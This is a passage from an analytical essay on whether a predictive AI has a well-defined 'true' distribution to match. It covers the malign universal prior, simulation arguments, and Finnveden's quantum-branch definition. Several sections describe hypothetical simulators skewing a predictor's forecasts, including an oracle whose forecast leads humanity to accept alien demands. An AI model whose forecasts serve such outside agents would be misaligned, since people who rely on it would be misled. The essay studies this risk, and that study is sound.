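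The simulation hypothesis must also specify when the agents intervene. Few moments have short descriptions, so the likely times for an intervention become rarer, and the hypothesis loses weight whenever one passes without an intervention. If it gives each of ten such moments a 50% chance of an intervention and none occurs, its weight falls by a factor of about a thousand. Wei Dai had suggested that the agents could avoid this by ending old simulations and starting new ones from the latest state of an undisturbed history. Wyeth still expects Predictoria to learn eventually that nobody intervenes, though perhaps only after many years.

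The argument also holds only if Adversaria meets many conditions. Its laws must be simple, and intelligent life must evolve fairly early, because very late times can take many bits to specify. Its inhabitants must have enormous computing power and care what happens in other universes. Wyeth concludes that the argument has no obvious logical flaw, but guesses that the universal prior probably isn't malign in practice.

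### When the setting makes it worse

The convergence theorem limits only the total loss, so it doesn't settle the dispute. Agents who keep giving false forecasts lose their weight, but they need to mislead us only once. They can also wait for questions whose answers we never observe. If we ask which of two treaties would lead to a longer peace and then sign one of them, nobody observes what the other would have done, so the agents lose no weight for a false forecast about it.

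The theorem also requires a computable source. A world in which people act on an uncomputable predictor's forecasts is generally not computable, so the guarantee can fail when the forecasts influence events. Whether a universal prior is malign therefore depends on both the programs it contains and how people use it. The agents have little opportunity to act when data is plentiful, feedback is prompt and the world doesn't react to the forecasts.

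Finnveden's first proposal uses the prior under much worse conditions, because the training data are finite and the prior is mainly needed to supply probabilities for prompts that have no recorded answer. The commenter who doubted that prediction is a well-defined problem also added that a universal prior is probably accurate enough about the world to bring back self-fulfilling forecasts.

The simulating agents' advantage may be smaller on average when the data is text from many prompts. A program that predicts one camera has to specify the camera's location, which the agents can supply in few bits. Text has no single location to supply because it comes from millions of writers in different places and periods, and most prompts have no connection with any decision the agents care about. The rare prompts that do matter to them remain a problem.

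Finnveden's own reason for rejecting the proposal is practical. If a conditioned universal prior defines optimal performance, hardly any loss function is outer aligned at optimum, so the term no longer distinguishes good objectives from bad ones. This is a fair objection to a definition that we are free to choose. It would be weaker if the universe really had a true prior, because a prior could be true even if using it made the term less useful.

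### Should an ideal predictor know whether its world is a simulation?

Simulators could also matter because we might be living in a simulation ourselves. Finnveden wants the ideal predictor to treat whether we are as a fixed fact about its environment. It should forecast what will happen in the real world if the world is real, and what the simulation will show if we are in one. He sees a danger only if the world is real but the predictor thinks there is a substantial probability that it is a simulation. The supposed simulators would then influence its forecasts, and through them the real world, even though nobody is simulating anything.

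A commenter objected that nobody can tell from the inside whether a world is a simulation, so a predictor that is always right about a real world must always assume that its world is real. The commenter thought such a predictor defective because, as a general rule, one shouldn't make an AI system assume things that may be false. The commenter also worried that the assumption might prevent an AI system from cooperating with agents in other worlds, which some people hope will be useful. Finnveden thought such cooperation could wait until people had safely built advanced AI and had time to think about it.

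He answered the main objection by saying that a definition of optimal performance may require more competence than any real system has. Even with infinite data, a predictor could not distinguish a real world from a perfect simulation that nobody disturbs, but it would not need to, because the correct forecasts would be the same in both. If the simulators did intervene, their interventions would appear somewhere in the data. His standard does not even require the predictor's output to deny that we live in a simulation. Finnveden thinks there is a decent chance that he lives in one, so a perfect imitation of him would express the same doubt.

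The commenter accepted his terminology but still argued that Hubinger's footnote excludes malign priors only if our world is not a simulation. Finnveden answered that if malign simulators do run our world, a predictor that foresees their interventions is simply accurate. He added that such simulators can make our AI systems behave as they like anyway, because they control everything.

They disagree because they use different information sets. Finnveden's includes one extra fact, which gives a coherent standard for scoring forecasts after the event. The commenter is right that no real system could know this fact, so we cannot train a model to meet the standard by giving it better evidence. A designer would have to build in the assumption that the world is real and accept the risk of being wrong. Finnveden's reason for accepting this risk is that most simulations are probably short, so our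 actions matter far more if our world is real, unless there are enough simulations to outweigh this.

### The argument from branching worlds

In a related debate about how AI systems should reason, David Matolcsi argued that an AI system could have good reason to believe it was in a simulation. Suppose that people build advanced AI safely in half of all histories, and an AI system takes over in the other half. Each successful civilisation later runs two simulations of an AI takeover. For every 100 histories, there are then 50 real takeovers and 100 simulated ones, so an AI system that knows only this and sees itself taking over should assign a probability of 2/3 to being in a simulation.

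dxu, a commenter, replied with an argument about program lengths. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, the world constantly divides into branches, each with its own history and a weight. A program that reproduces the data of a real AI system has to compute the branching universe and select a branch. For a simulated system, the program must do all this and then find the simulation inside the branch, so it is longer and has less weight. There may be many simulations, but most would run in much later branches. The number of branches grows exponentially with time, so selecting a later one takes more bits.

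Matolcsi's side can answer that the first program also has to locate one computer on one planet at one time within its branch, and that this may take as many bits as locating the simulation. That is a fair reply about the pointers, but it doesn't address the point about later branches. Wei Dai's comparison doesn't help with that point, because Wei Dai assumed universes without branches.

dxu's second argument concerns which histories the simulators choose. They do not know exactly which histories occur with substantial weight in the quantum world, so they have to spread their simulations over many that merely look plausible. Suppose that for every history that really occurs, there are about a million (2^20) plausible ones, and that the simulators choose evenly among them all. There are still twice as many simulated takeovers as real ones. But for any history that really occurs, there are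 only 2/2^20 simulated copies for each real one, so an AI system that knew its history was among them would give a probability of about one in 500,000 to being in a simulation. If it knew that its history never occurs in reality, it would be certain that it was in one.

Each answer is right for the predictor it describes. A predictor with limited computing power cannot tell which histories occur, so it should assign a probability of 2/3. A predictor with unlimited computing power can work out which histories occur from the laws of physics, so it will be nearly certain one way or the other. Its probabilities still average 2/3, as expected when two good forecasters have different information. dxu accepts this limitation, noting that the argument relies on Solomonoff's predictor being able to distinguish a perfect simulation from a very good one, which no limited reasoner can do. If the simulators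 could choose each history exactly as often as physics produces it, even the unlimited predictor would have to assign 2/3.

In this example, then, an ideal predictor would usually know whether its world was a simulation without anyone stipulating the answer. This supports Finnveden's treatment of the question, but only for a predictor that already has the right laws of physics and branch weights. A universal prior conditioned on finite text is not guaranteed to have either.

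### If there is only one universe

So far we have assumed that someone chose a universal prior. If our universe was drawn from a prior, we might not have to choose one.

Drawing a ball from an urn requires other balls and a process that selects one. If ours is the only universe, it is hard to say what would correspond to either. Physics may describe chance events inside the universe, and Finnveden's quantum proposal relies on them, but none of these events selected the laws or the starting conditions.

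Even if there was such an event, a single result would tell us little about the odds. Suppose one candidate prior gives our universe a probability of 2^(−300) and another gives it 2^(−500). The evidence favors the first by 200 bits, but it favors a third prior, which gives our universe a probability of 1, over both by even more. This third prior is the memoriser applied to a whole universe. We can reject it only by preferring simpler priors, and we have to choose a machine to measure simplicity. On this reading there may be a definite prior, but we could not identify it without choosing a machine, and the prior was supposed to make that choice unnecessary.

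### If every universe exists

The physicist Max Tegmark proposed that every mathematically possible universe exists. On this view, nothing selects one universe to be real, and the prior would have to describe how much weight each one gets.

If infinitely many universes had the same positive weight, the total would be infinite, and if each had zero weight, the total would be zero. Some universes must therefore have more weight than others, and the weights must eventually shrink as we go down the list, whatever order we list the universes in. The arithmetic gives us no reason to prefer one order over another. This includes the orders that put universes with short programs first, which seems natural but gives a different order for each universal machine.

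On one reading, the weights measure how real each universe is. Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, finds it plausible that such a measure is an objective fact that we might be able to discover. A commenter answered that choosing weights is more like choosing ethical values, although mathematical facts may make some choices more natural than others. Another commenter doubted that any coherent measure over all universes exists. If there is an objective measure, it gives exactly one distribution, and the idea of a true prior is coherent. But an evaluator would still need to know the measure, which our observations cannot show, for the same reason that one draw cannot reveal the odds. Matolcsi explains why weights that fall with description length feel intuitive, but does not say which language the descriptions should use.

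### Weights as degrees of concern

The weights can also be read as measuring how much someone cares about what happens in each world. Matolcsi reaches a similar view through a story about an honest oracle. Humanity must either go to war with some aliens or accept their unjust demands, and it asks the oracle whether humanity's President would approve of the war ten years later. In the real world the war would go well. But the oracle reasons that other civilisations can simulate such pivotal moments using few resources, so it is probably in a simulation. It also expects the simulators to favor the aliens, whose values are more common than ours, and to show it a disapproving President if it recommends war. It therefore predicts disapproval, and humanity accepts the demands.

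Suppose there are 1,000 simulated oracles for each real one, and the President approves of the war with probability 0.9 in reality and 0.1 in a simulation. If every oracle counts equally, the forecast is (0.9 + 1,000 × 0.1)/1,001, or about 0.10. Now suppose the real decision matters a million times as much as each simulated one, because it settles the future of many planets. If we weight the cases by importance, the same evidence gives a forecast of about 0.90.

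Matolcsi concludes that we should base decisions on expected values rather than raw probabilities. This is good advice, and it explains how a person could think we probably live in a simulation and still behave as if the world were real. But it doesn't help define a true distribution. Someone who cares only about the present generation would weight the cases differently from someone who cares about the next billion years, so their ideal predictors would differ. Fixing a person's values may make the distribution definite, but it would then describe those values as well as the world.

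### Weights for observers

So far, the weights have applied to whole universes. A predictor also needs probabilities for its next observation, but a large universe may contain many observers who have seen the same data and will see different things next. If there are infinitely many, counting them doesn't give a probability.

A proposal known as UDASSA, short for "universal distribution" and "absolute self-selection assumption", gives a weight to each moment of an observer's experience. The weight depends on the number of bits needed to describe the universe and then to locate the moment within it:

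weight = 2^−(bits for the universe + bits for the location)

If the universe takes 300 bits to specify and the location takes 200, the moment has a weight of 2^(−500). With suitable codes, the total weight stays finite even in an infinite universe, because most locations take many bits to specify. The probability that y comes next is the total weight of the moments in which someone has seen D and x and goes on to see y, divided by the total weight of all moments in which someone has seen D and x.

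This makes our experiences count for more if we are near something easy to describe. If a landmark shortens the description of nearby locations from 200 bits to 190, every moment of experience near it gets 1,024 times as much weight. Matolcsi finds this part of the theory very strange, and quotes a friend who joked that our souls must have gained a great deal when humanity created the hottest object in the known universe. A commenter pointed out that some natural particles have about 100,000 times the energy reached in our largest collider, so we may not have gained anything. But any alternative also has to give infinitely many moments a finite total weight, and it is unclear which rule would be less arbitrary.

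Matolcsi observes that this way of weighting moments is essentially the Solomonoff prior. On this reading, the "true" prior is a universal prior like the one we could have defined with Python. It gives a definite forecast once someone chooses a machine, but the theory provides no basis for choosing one. The language for describing locations also now matters as much as the language for describing laws.

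### A rule for what to expect next

The physicist Markus Müller starts from the observer rather than from a set of existing worlds. In *Law without law* (2017), he assumes only that Solomonoff induction correctly predicts an observer's future observations. He derives from this that, in the long run, it will seem to observers as if they live in a world with simple, computable, probabilistic laws. Something like an objective world, which most theories assume from the start, therefore emerges from a rule for what observers will see.

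*Algorithmic Idealism*, a later paper by Müller, begins with a dying patient in 2048 who has paid a company to simulate them after death. The patient asks the doctor whether they will wake up in the simulation. The doctor answers that this isn't a real question, because the patient already knows that there is a human being now and that a computer will be running a program later. Müller thinks the question is a good one, and that a complete list of facts about the world would not answer it. He intends his theory to answer it by specifying what an observer should expect, given everything they have experienced so far.

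This changes the dispute about simulations, because the patient's expectations should depend on their past observations and the universal prior, not on whether a particular computer is running. Müller concludes that switching off a simulation does not, in general, end the experiences of those inside it. Simulators would matter only if they changed what an observer sees, which is close to Finnveden's view that only simulators who intervene are a concern.

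Under Müller's postulate, each new observation is drawn from the universal prior conditioned on the earlier ones, so "drawn" has a clear meaning without a universe having to be drawn. But the apparent world emerges only in the long run, where the choice of machine makes little difference. For a finite text and an unusual prompt, two machines can still give very different probabilities, such as 0.599 and 0.051. If nature used one particular machine, the postulate would give exactly one true distribution. Otherwise it gives a family of laws, one for each machine.

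If the postulate or UDASSA is correct, and simulators have most of the weight, then a malign forecast correctly states what someone with our data should expect to see. Wyeth once rejected the malign prior argument for a similar reason, arguing that if a sound prior gives a high probability to our being in a simulation, we should believe it too, and nobody has attacked us. Finnveden considers a system that forecasts the next piece of data by how often it follows the training data across the whole multiverse, and expects it to be misaligned even if we train it only to imitate people. Its forecasts could be ideal by that standard and still lead people in a real world who rely on them to make decisions that serve the simulators.

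## Can quantum branches supply the distribution?

Finnveden's third proposal takes its probabilities from quantum mechanics instead of program lengths. Quantum theory assigns a probability to each possible outcome of an event, and physicists have tested these probabilities for a century. If we apply them to the ways the internet could have turned out, we get a distribution that includes text nobody in our world has written.

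### Branches and the Born rule

Quantum mechanics describes a physical system by a state, which is a sum of components. Each component stands for one possible result of a measurement and has a coefficient called an amplitude. For an atom that may have decayed, the state might be

0.8 · (decayed) + 0.6 · (intact)

The Born rule, which Max Born proposed in 1926, turns amplitudes into probabilities by squaring their size. A measurement of this atom therefore has a 0.64 probability of finding it decayed and a 0.36 probability of finding it intact. Adlam and Barandes (2026), in *Against Many Worlds*, note that experiments have confirmed predictions of this kind to up to 13 decimal places.

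Amplitudes can be negative or complex numbers, so two components that lead to the same result can cancel out, an effect called interference. If the decay sets off a detector, and the detector disturbs the air and the people in the room, the two components soon differ in the positions of a huge number of particles and practically stop interfering, which is called decoherence. On the many-worlds interpretation, which Hugh Everett proposed in the 1950s, both components continue to exist as separate Everett branches. A branch's weight is the squared magnitude of its amplitude. Weights multiply along a history, so if someone in the branch of weight 0.64 then measures a second atom with even odds, that branch divides into two branches of weight 0.32 each.

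On single-world interpretations, such as the Copenhagen interpretation, only one result occurs, and the Born rule gives its chance.

### The branch definition

*Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum* defines the true distribution using quantum branches. We choose a past moment, such as the formation of the Earth or the creation of the internet, and consider every future that could follow from it, with quantum events as the only source of chance. We weight these futures by the Born rule and keep only the worlds that contain, in 2020, a model with GPT-3's architecture trained on GPT-3's training data. Most of the remaining worlds also contain a validation set, which is text that the researchers held back from training. The true distribution is the distribution of text across these validation sets, each weighted by the Born-rule weight of its world.

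Finnveden expects sensible results because the training data record so many details of our world that any world with the same data must closely resemble ours. Smaller details would differ, so the unseen text should vary widely and fairly. The definition also gives a forecast for every prompt. According to Adlam and Barandes, almost any conceivable pattern of events occurs in some branch. Some branch therefore has the prompt in its validation set, much as any given string has a program that prints it.

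Suppose there are three possible worlds. World A has weight 0.6 and world B has weight 0.3, and both contain the training data. World C has weight 0.1 and doesn't contain the data. Discarding C leaves a total weight of 0.9, so A's new weight is 0.6/0.9, or two thirds, and B's is one third.

Now suppose that a certain prompt begins one in a million documents in A's validation set and four in a million in B's. The next word is "storm" 90% of the time in A and 30% of the time in B. The ideal forecast for "storm" is then

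(2/3 × 1 × 0.9 + 1/3 × 4 × 0.3) / (2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 4) = 0.5

Averaging 0.9 and 0.3 with weights of two thirds and one third gives 0.7, which is too high because the prompt is more common in B and so is evidence for B.

### Counting runs and documents

Suppose the researchers in world B trained the model twice on the same data. If each training run counts separately, B contributes 2 × 0.3 = 0.6, the same as A, and A's share falls from two thirds to one half. Finnveden mentions this complication, along with validation sets of different sizes, and doesn't think either matters much.

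The Born rule does not specify how to count the runs. Albrecht and Phillips discuss a general version of this problem in *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse* (2012), and credit it to the physicist Don Page. Suppose the universe contains two identical observers in different places. Quantum theory gives probabilities for what each will see, but none for what "I" will see if I don't know which of the two I am. That also requires the odds of being each observer, which have to come from outside the quantum state.

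In *Quantum Probability as an Application of Data Compression Principles*, Randall (2016) suggests dividing a branch's Born weight equally among the copies inside it. Under this rule, B's two runs split its weight of 0.3, and A's share stays at two thirds.

A third option is to pool all the documents, which gives more weight to a world with more unseen text. The table compares the three rules on the "storm" prompt and on a second prompt that is equally common in both worlds. The second prompt's most likely continuation has a probability of 0.52 in A and 0.50 in B. In the last row, the model is trained once in each world, but B's validation set is ten times as large as A's.

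| Rule | A's share | Forecast for the common prompt | Forecast for "storm" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each world counts by its Born weight | 0.667 | 0.513 | 0.50 |
| Each training run counts separately | 0.5 | 0.510 | 0.42 |
| Each document counts separately | 0.167 | 0.503 | 0.33 |

Finnveden is right about common prompts, where the worlds nearly agree. For rare prompts where they disagree, the choice of rule can change the ideal forecast considerably. Randall's rule seems the best of the three because it adds nothing to the weights from physics.

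### When the history begins and ends

Finnveden names two possible starting moments without comparing them, but they can give different answers. Suppose someone wrote a letter in 1950 attributing a shipwreck to a storm, and the letter is in an archive and has never been put online. If the history starts in 1980, the letter already exists, and practically every later world contains the same words. The ideal predictor then gives "storm" a probability close to 1. If the history starts 4 billion years ago, worlds with the same training data can contain different letters. Perhaps the wreck is attributed to a storm in 70% of these worlds by weight and to a collision in the rest, so the ideal predictor gives "storm" a probability of 0.7.

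In general, let s be a possible state of the world in 1980, D the training data and y the unseen text. The early start gives

P(y | D) = Σ P(s | D) · P(y | D, s)

where the sum runs over all the states s that could have arisen by then. The later start keeps only the term for the state that did arise and gives it a weight of 1. The two agree only if the training data already reveal everything about 1980 that matters for y.

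The starting moment therefore determines what the ideal predictor knows, which is the training data plus the full physical state of the world at that moment. A real model that learns only from text can at best give "storm" a probability of 0.7, for a loss of 0.51 bits on the actual letter. That model is optimal if the history starts early, but no text-only model can be optimal if it starts in 1980. This makes an early start fairer, though it still gives the predictor some facts that are not in the text, such as what the young Earth was made of.

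The 2020 cut-off excludes simulations. Finnveden explains in a footnote that without it, the definition would include worlds where humanity's descendants simulate their ancestors, and the simulated researchers might train GPT-3 too. Suppose a later civilisation in world A simulates the training 1,000 times and changes the unseen text each time. If every run counts separately, text from the real runs in A and B makes up only 0.15% of the distribution. If the runs in a world share its weight, real text makes up 33%, nearly all of it from B. Either rule needs the cut-off. "2020" must also mean physical time elapsed since the start, because a simulated calendar can show any date.

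### Is everyday chance quantum?

The definition works only if tiny quantum differences grow into differences in what people write. Otherwise, every future from the chosen moment would contain almost the same text, so the validation sets would be nearly identical and a model that had memorised ours would be close to ideal.

Albrecht and Phillips argue that quantum branches supply the distribution, and make the much stronger claim that every successful practical use of probability has a quantum origin. Their main evidence is a calculation about colliding balls. A quantum object cannot have both an exact position and an exact momentum, so there is a minimum uncertainty about how far off-centre two balls will collide. Each collision multiplies this uncertainty by about 1 + 2l/r, where r is the radius of a ball and l is the average distance it travels between collisions. Albrecht and Phillips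 calculate how many collisions it takes for the uncertainty to reach a ball's radius, at which point it is unsettled which ball will take part in the next collision.

| System | Collisions before quantum uncertainty dominates |
|---|---|
| Air | −0.3 |
| Water at body temperature | 0.6 |
| Billiards | 8 |
| Bumper cars | 25 |

For billiards, the initial uncertainty is about 5 × 10^(−17) metres, far smaller than an atomic nucleus. But each collision multiplies it by about 70, so after eight collisions it is about 3 centimetres. A calculated number of collisions below 1 means the formula has broken down, because quantum uncertainty already dominates at the first collision. Albrecht and Phillips conclude that all randomness in air and water is quantum.

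They then trace the outcome of a coin toss back to water. The timing of human nerve signals varies by about a millisecond. Other researchers had argued that this variation comes from the random opening of channels in nerve cells, and the surrounding fluid jostles the molecules in these channels. In Albrecht and Phillips's example, the timing errors change the coin's time in the air by about 0.7 milliseconds. Since the coin turns more than 600 times a second, this changes its rotation by about half a turn, enough to swap heads and tails.

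That example assumes a very energetic toss. The coin is 1 centimetre wide and leaves the hand at 10 metres per second, fast enough to rise about 5 metres. For a coin 2 centimetres wide that leaves the hand at 4 metres per second, the same formulas give less than a tenth of a turn, which usually wouldn't change the result. Albrecht and Phillips accept that they have left out significant factors and offer the calculation only as a plausibility argument.

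The branch definition doesn't depend on coin tosses being unpredictable at the moment of the throw. Quantum differences have at least 40 years to grow, and the air and the nervous system both amplify them. Futures from the same moment therefore plausibly contain very different text, even if Albrecht and Phillips are wrong that all practical probability is quantum.

Albrecht and Phillips say that a single counterexample would refute their stronger claim. They discuss one proposed by the physicist Sean Carroll, a bet on the millionth digit of π, which no quantum event influences. They reply that such a bet is fair only if whoever picks the digit does so without regard to its value, and that this choice depends on a brain or a roulette wheel. Under the branch definition, the digit is the same in every world, so the ideal predictor is certain of it, but the choice of which digits to ask about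 or print varies between worlds.

Finnveden also describes a version that doesn't mention quantum mechanics. A macrostate is a coarse description of the world, such as where everyone is, what they are saying and what the weather is like. A microstate specifies every particle, and many microstates fit each macrostate. We could assume that the ideal predictor knows the macrostate at the start of some year but not the microstate. Over time, different microstates would lead to different macrostates and so to different text.

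Finnveden thinks this would probably give the same results, but that the line between macrostates and microstates is much vaguer than quantum mechanics. For example, it is unclear whether a coarse description of the world includes the words of the unread letter. We would also have to decide how probable each microstate is. Physicists have standard distributions for this, such as the Boltzmann distribution for a gas at a fixed temperature. Albrecht and Phillips expect that one could in principle derive such distributions from the quantum state, which would support Finnveden's guess that the two versions agree.

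### Does the definition need a finished physics?

The commenter who doubted that prediction is a well-defined problem objected that a physical quantum prior "requires a solution to quantum gravity". Physicists have no accepted theory that combines quantum mechanics with gravity, so nobody can write down the exact law by which the world's state changes. (The commenter had the same worry about self-fulfilling forecasts here as with a universal prior.)

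The objection is strongest if someone has to calculate the distribution. But a definition can refer to the actual laws of nature even if nobody knows them, just as one can talk about the exact number of grains of sand on a beach without having counted them. The same is true of the world's exact state at the starting moment. The approximate weights of most ordinary events probably don't depend on quantum gravity, since chemistry and nerve signals involve only well-understood physics.

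A more serious risk is that the true laws contain nothing corresponding to Born weights. Kent (2009), in *One world versus many*, suspects that quantum theory may fail when applied to the whole universe, and that interference may break down somewhere between the microscopic and the macroscopic scale. If new laws replaced the Born rule with slightly different chances, we could use those instead, but if the laws were completely deterministic, there would be no chance events for the definition to use.

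One could try to avoid the problem by using a universal prior to choose the laws. This would bring back the choice of machine, but it wouldn't conflict with the Born rule on simple quantum events. A fair quantum coin is a computable source with a short program, so the convergence theorem applies to it. *Born rule or universal prior?* originally argued that there was a conflict, because the Born rule implies that a million tosses of such a coin will almost certainly give a string that no short program can print, whereas a universal prior seems to favor a more compressible string. After discussion with commenters, the author accepted that this argument was wrong.

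### How to read text off a quantum state

Even with the right laws, the state of the world is a mathematical object with no labels marking which parts are text. To apply the branch definition, we need a rule for dividing the state into branches, finding the computers in each branch, identifying GPT-3 and its training data, and decoding the validation set.

In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel call rules of this kind bridge rules. A bridge rule translates the basic quantities of a physical theory into an observer's data, such as a camera's pixel values. The laws of physics give no observer a special place, so they do not include such rules. Kosoy and Appel think a bridge rule probably takes more bits to describe than the laws themselves.

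It is also hard to get a continuous stream of observations from the Born rule. Suppose we use the rule to pick an arrangement of matter and record what a camera sees in it. If we pick again a moment later without regard to the first choice, the recording will jump between unrelated histories. If we instead fix every particle at the exact position we found and let the state evolve, the particles' momenta become almost completely random, because a quantum object with an exact position has no definite momentum. A workable rule has to preserve the record of earlier observations without fixing everything else.

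The branch definition avoids much of this difficulty because it needs only a snapshot of each world, so we don't have to link one observation to the next. In 2020, each world either contains physical records of the training data or does not, and the validation set is another record in the same world. We still have to identify our own branch at the starting moment, since on the many-worlds interpretation the universe had already divided many times by then.

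Interference between branches never quite disappears, so there is no exact point at which one branch becomes two. This would matter if we counted branches, but it has little effect on the total weight of the worlds with a given record. The choice of decoding rule could matter more. With a contrived enough code, we could read any text into the atoms of a rock. An evaluator can choose an ordinary code, such as the one that computers already use to store text, but physics doesn't require this choice.

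Kosoy and Appel want to replace hand-written bridge rules with a mathematical operation called the bridge transform. Their hypotheses describe which physical states are possible and what various programs would output. The transform then determines which programs the physical world runs. An agent can locate itself in the universe by finding where its program is running and with what inputs.

This might suit the branch definition well, since whether a world contains GPT-3 trained on certain data depends partly on which computations have taken place there. But Kosoy and Appel had established only the framework's basic properties, for finite sets, and had not yet proved that it makes learning faster. A later application of the framework to quantum mechanics suggests that it might also change the set of worlds, because in that account only some branches exist. Each copy of an agent still sees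 results that match the Born rule in the long run if decoherence occurs.

### Do the weights deserve the name of probability?

In *The Born Probabilities*, Yudkowsky considers an experiment that leads to one branch where a person sees an atom on the left and another where they see it on the right. Both branches always exist, so he asks what the Born probabilities could be probabilities of, and calls this an open problem.

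Treating all branches as equally probable makes the probability of a result depend on irrelevant events that divide the branches. Suppose the atom is on the left with weight 0.64 and on the right with weight 0.36. Counting the two branches equally gives each side a probability of 1/2. If someone in the left branch then measures a second atom with even odds, that branch splits in two and the probability of left rises to 2/3, although nothing has happened to the first atom. The Born weights for left still add up to 0.32 + 0.32 = 0.64. Randall points to a theorem that any probabilities for quantum results must follow the Born rule if they add up properly and if the probability of a result doesn't depend on how we describe the alternatives to it. But the theorem doesn't explain why branches should have probabilities at all.

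David Deutsch tried to answer this in 1999 with decision theory. According to *Everettian probabilities, the Deutsch-Wallace theorem and the Principal Principle* (2020), he treated statements about probability as statements about a rational decision maker's preferences, and wanted to show that the Born rule does not have to be an extra postulate.

The argument relies mainly on symmetry. Suppose a bet pays $1 in one of two branches with equal amplitudes and nothing in the other. Swapping the two branches does not change the state, so an agent has no reason to value this bet differently from one that pays in the other branch. The two bets together always pay $1, so each is worth $0.50. If the branches have weights of 2/3 and 1/3, we can let an irrelevant event divide the heavier one into two equal branches. A bet on the heavier branch then pays in two of three branches with equal amplitudes,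 so it is worth about $0.67, as the Born rule implies.

The argument needs premises beyond quantum mechanics. *Everettian Rationality*, David Wallace's defense of Deutsch, lists premises that include a fairly strong set of axioms about rational choice and the assumptions that branching can be treated as a kind of uncertainty and that agents don't care how a device carries out a given measurement. Wallace later developed the argument in *A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions* (2009).

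Critics think the premises already contain probability. In *Quantum Probability from Decision Theory?*, Barnum, Caves and colleagues (1999) make this objection to Deutsch's original derivation. Kent argues that some coherent, rational strategies violate some of Wallace's axioms. He also constructs simple many-worlds models in which branch weights play no part in rational decisions or in testing theories. In *Guildenstern and Rosencrantz in Quantumland*, Duhamel and Raymond-Robichaud (2011) reply that some of Kent's worries apply equally to single-world theories.

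Adlam and Barandes object to any derivation of this kind. The natural reason to be rational in Wallace's sense is that we will then probably do better, but this reason relies on probability, which the argument was supposed to establish. Some branches contain people who consistently act irrationally and succeed anyway, and we cannot dismiss those branches as improbable until we know that low weight means low probability.

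Others start from an observer who knows the state of the universe but not which branch they are in, and use symmetries of the state to fix the observer's degrees of belief. Adlam and Barandes compare this to predicting where a dart will land from the shape of the board. The symmetry of a round board doesn't determine where darts land, because that depends on how people throw, and the many-worlds picture has nothing corresponding to the throw. Similarly, if 43 of the 100 marbles in a jar are red, the fraction 43% becomes a probability only when someone picks a marble in a suitable way.

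But we can calculate an average without picking anything. The average mass of the marbles in the jar is well defined even if nobody picks one, and so is a predictor's average loss over all branches, weighted by squared amplitude. Even if Adlam and Barandes are right, the branch definition still gives exactly one distribution.

Their objection challenges the reason for caring about this average. If the weights are chances, we can expect a predictor with a low average loss to do well in our world. Otherwise, someone in a particular branch needs another reason to prefer this average to any other. Past success doesn't easily provide one, because some branches share our whole past and then stop following the Born rule. Someone who accepts many worlds therefore needs either the Deutsch-Wallace argument or an additional principle that we should treat weights as chances.

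### If only one world exists

Finnveden notes that the definition works equally well if only one world exists. Suppose that A happened and that B and C never did. At the starting moment, A had a chance of 0.6, B 0.3 and C 0.1. Given the training data, the chance of A is again two thirds, and the ideal forecast for "storm" is again 0.5. The calculation is the same, but B is now a world that could have existed and didn't. Adlam and Barandes's argument doesn't affect this version, because they direct it only at many worlds and accept that the Born rule is extremely well confirmed.

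In the single-world theory of Louis de Broglie and David Bohm, particles always have definite positions and follow deterministic laws, and results look random because nobody knows the exact starting positions. The ideal predictor must not know these positions either, because it could otherwise work out everything that follows. With that restriction, the theory gives the same weights as the Born rule.

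Kent goes further and describes a single-world physics without fundamental probabilities. The theory is a program that takes an unknown string of 0s and 1s as input, and the string determines how every chance event turns out. For example, the strings 00, 01 and 10 might make an atom decay and 11 leave it intact. An ordinary theory would give the decay a probability of 3/4, but Kent's version makes no prediction about which string is the real one. We prefer one such theory to another because it is simpler or more elegant and fits the data.

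We can still construct a distribution from this theory by giving each string equal weight, which recovers the 3/4. But the equal weights would be our choice rather than a fact about nature. We would also need simplicity to choose the theory, though it would no longer directly determine the weight of each text, as it does under a universal prior.

### The outcome pump and the charge of contrivance

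Treutlein suggests a similar source for a prior over possible worlds, Yudkowsky's outcome pump, an imaginary time machine that resets history until a chosen outcome occurs. The user ends up in a history drawn from all those that lead to the outcome, in proportion to their original probabilities. The branch definition selects worlds in the same way. The chosen outcome is that someone has trained GPT-3 on its actual training data by 2020, and discarding world C corresponds to a reset.

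Yudkowsky invented the pump to show how a wish can go wrong. If the chosen outcome is that your mother is far away from a burning building, an explosion that throws her out of it would satisfy the wish. The less likely the chosen outcome is, the more likely the remaining histories are to reach it in a strange way.

The exact text of a large training set is extremely unlikely, so we should check whether strange histories dominate there too. Suppose the data contain a billion characters, and ordinary human writing produces them with a probability of about 2^(−1 billion), or one bit per character. Monkeys hitting 27 keys at random would produce the same text with a probability of about 2^(−4.75 billion). Worlds where people wrote the text therefore have far more weight, which supports Finnveden's view that the remaining worlds resemble ours. However, a rare prompt, such as Finnveden's example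 of the correct factors of RSA-2048, adds a further condition and may select stranger worlds.

Treutlein adds two cautions about the pump that also apply to the branch definition. We would still need a way to extract text from possible worlds, and a model might never learn this prior from its training text alone.

Finnveden himself worries that the definition is contrived. He points out that we would have wanted a way to define what else could have happened even if quantum mechanics hadn't offered a convenient one, so there ought to be a less artificial method. We can test this by imagining a deterministic universe where people write text and train models much as we do. Only one future follows from any exact starting state, so there is only one possible validation set, and a model that has memorised it is the ideal predictor. Yet learning a language from a finite amount of text would be the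 same task there as here, and people would still distinguish learning from memorisation. The macrostate version would give them a suitable distribution, but only after they had decided which facts about their world the predictor could use.

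## Can the branch definition be extended to data labelled by people?

For data labelled by people, *Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum* offers a simpler standard than a spread of branches. The labeller is a particular person in a particular room, so an evaluator can ask what that person would have answered if only the picture on the screen had been different. The paper also suggests briefly that the branch definition could apply to labelled data, but the two standards can give different forecasts for the same photograph.

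### Changing only the question

Finnveden calls the counterfactual impossible, because the labeller received one input and not another. He explains it with notation from Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematics of cause and effect. The ordinary conditional probability p(y | x) is the probability of answer y among the cases where input x occurs. Pearl's p(y | do(x)) is the probability of y if someone outside the system sets the input to x.

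Let w stand for everything else that affects the answer, including who gives it. If w is already settled before the input appears, then

p(y | x) = Σ p(w | x) · p(y | w, x)

p(y | do(x)) = Σ p(w) · p(y | w, x)

where both sums run over the possible values of w. In the first formula the input is evidence about w. In the second it is not, because an outsider chose the input without looking at w.

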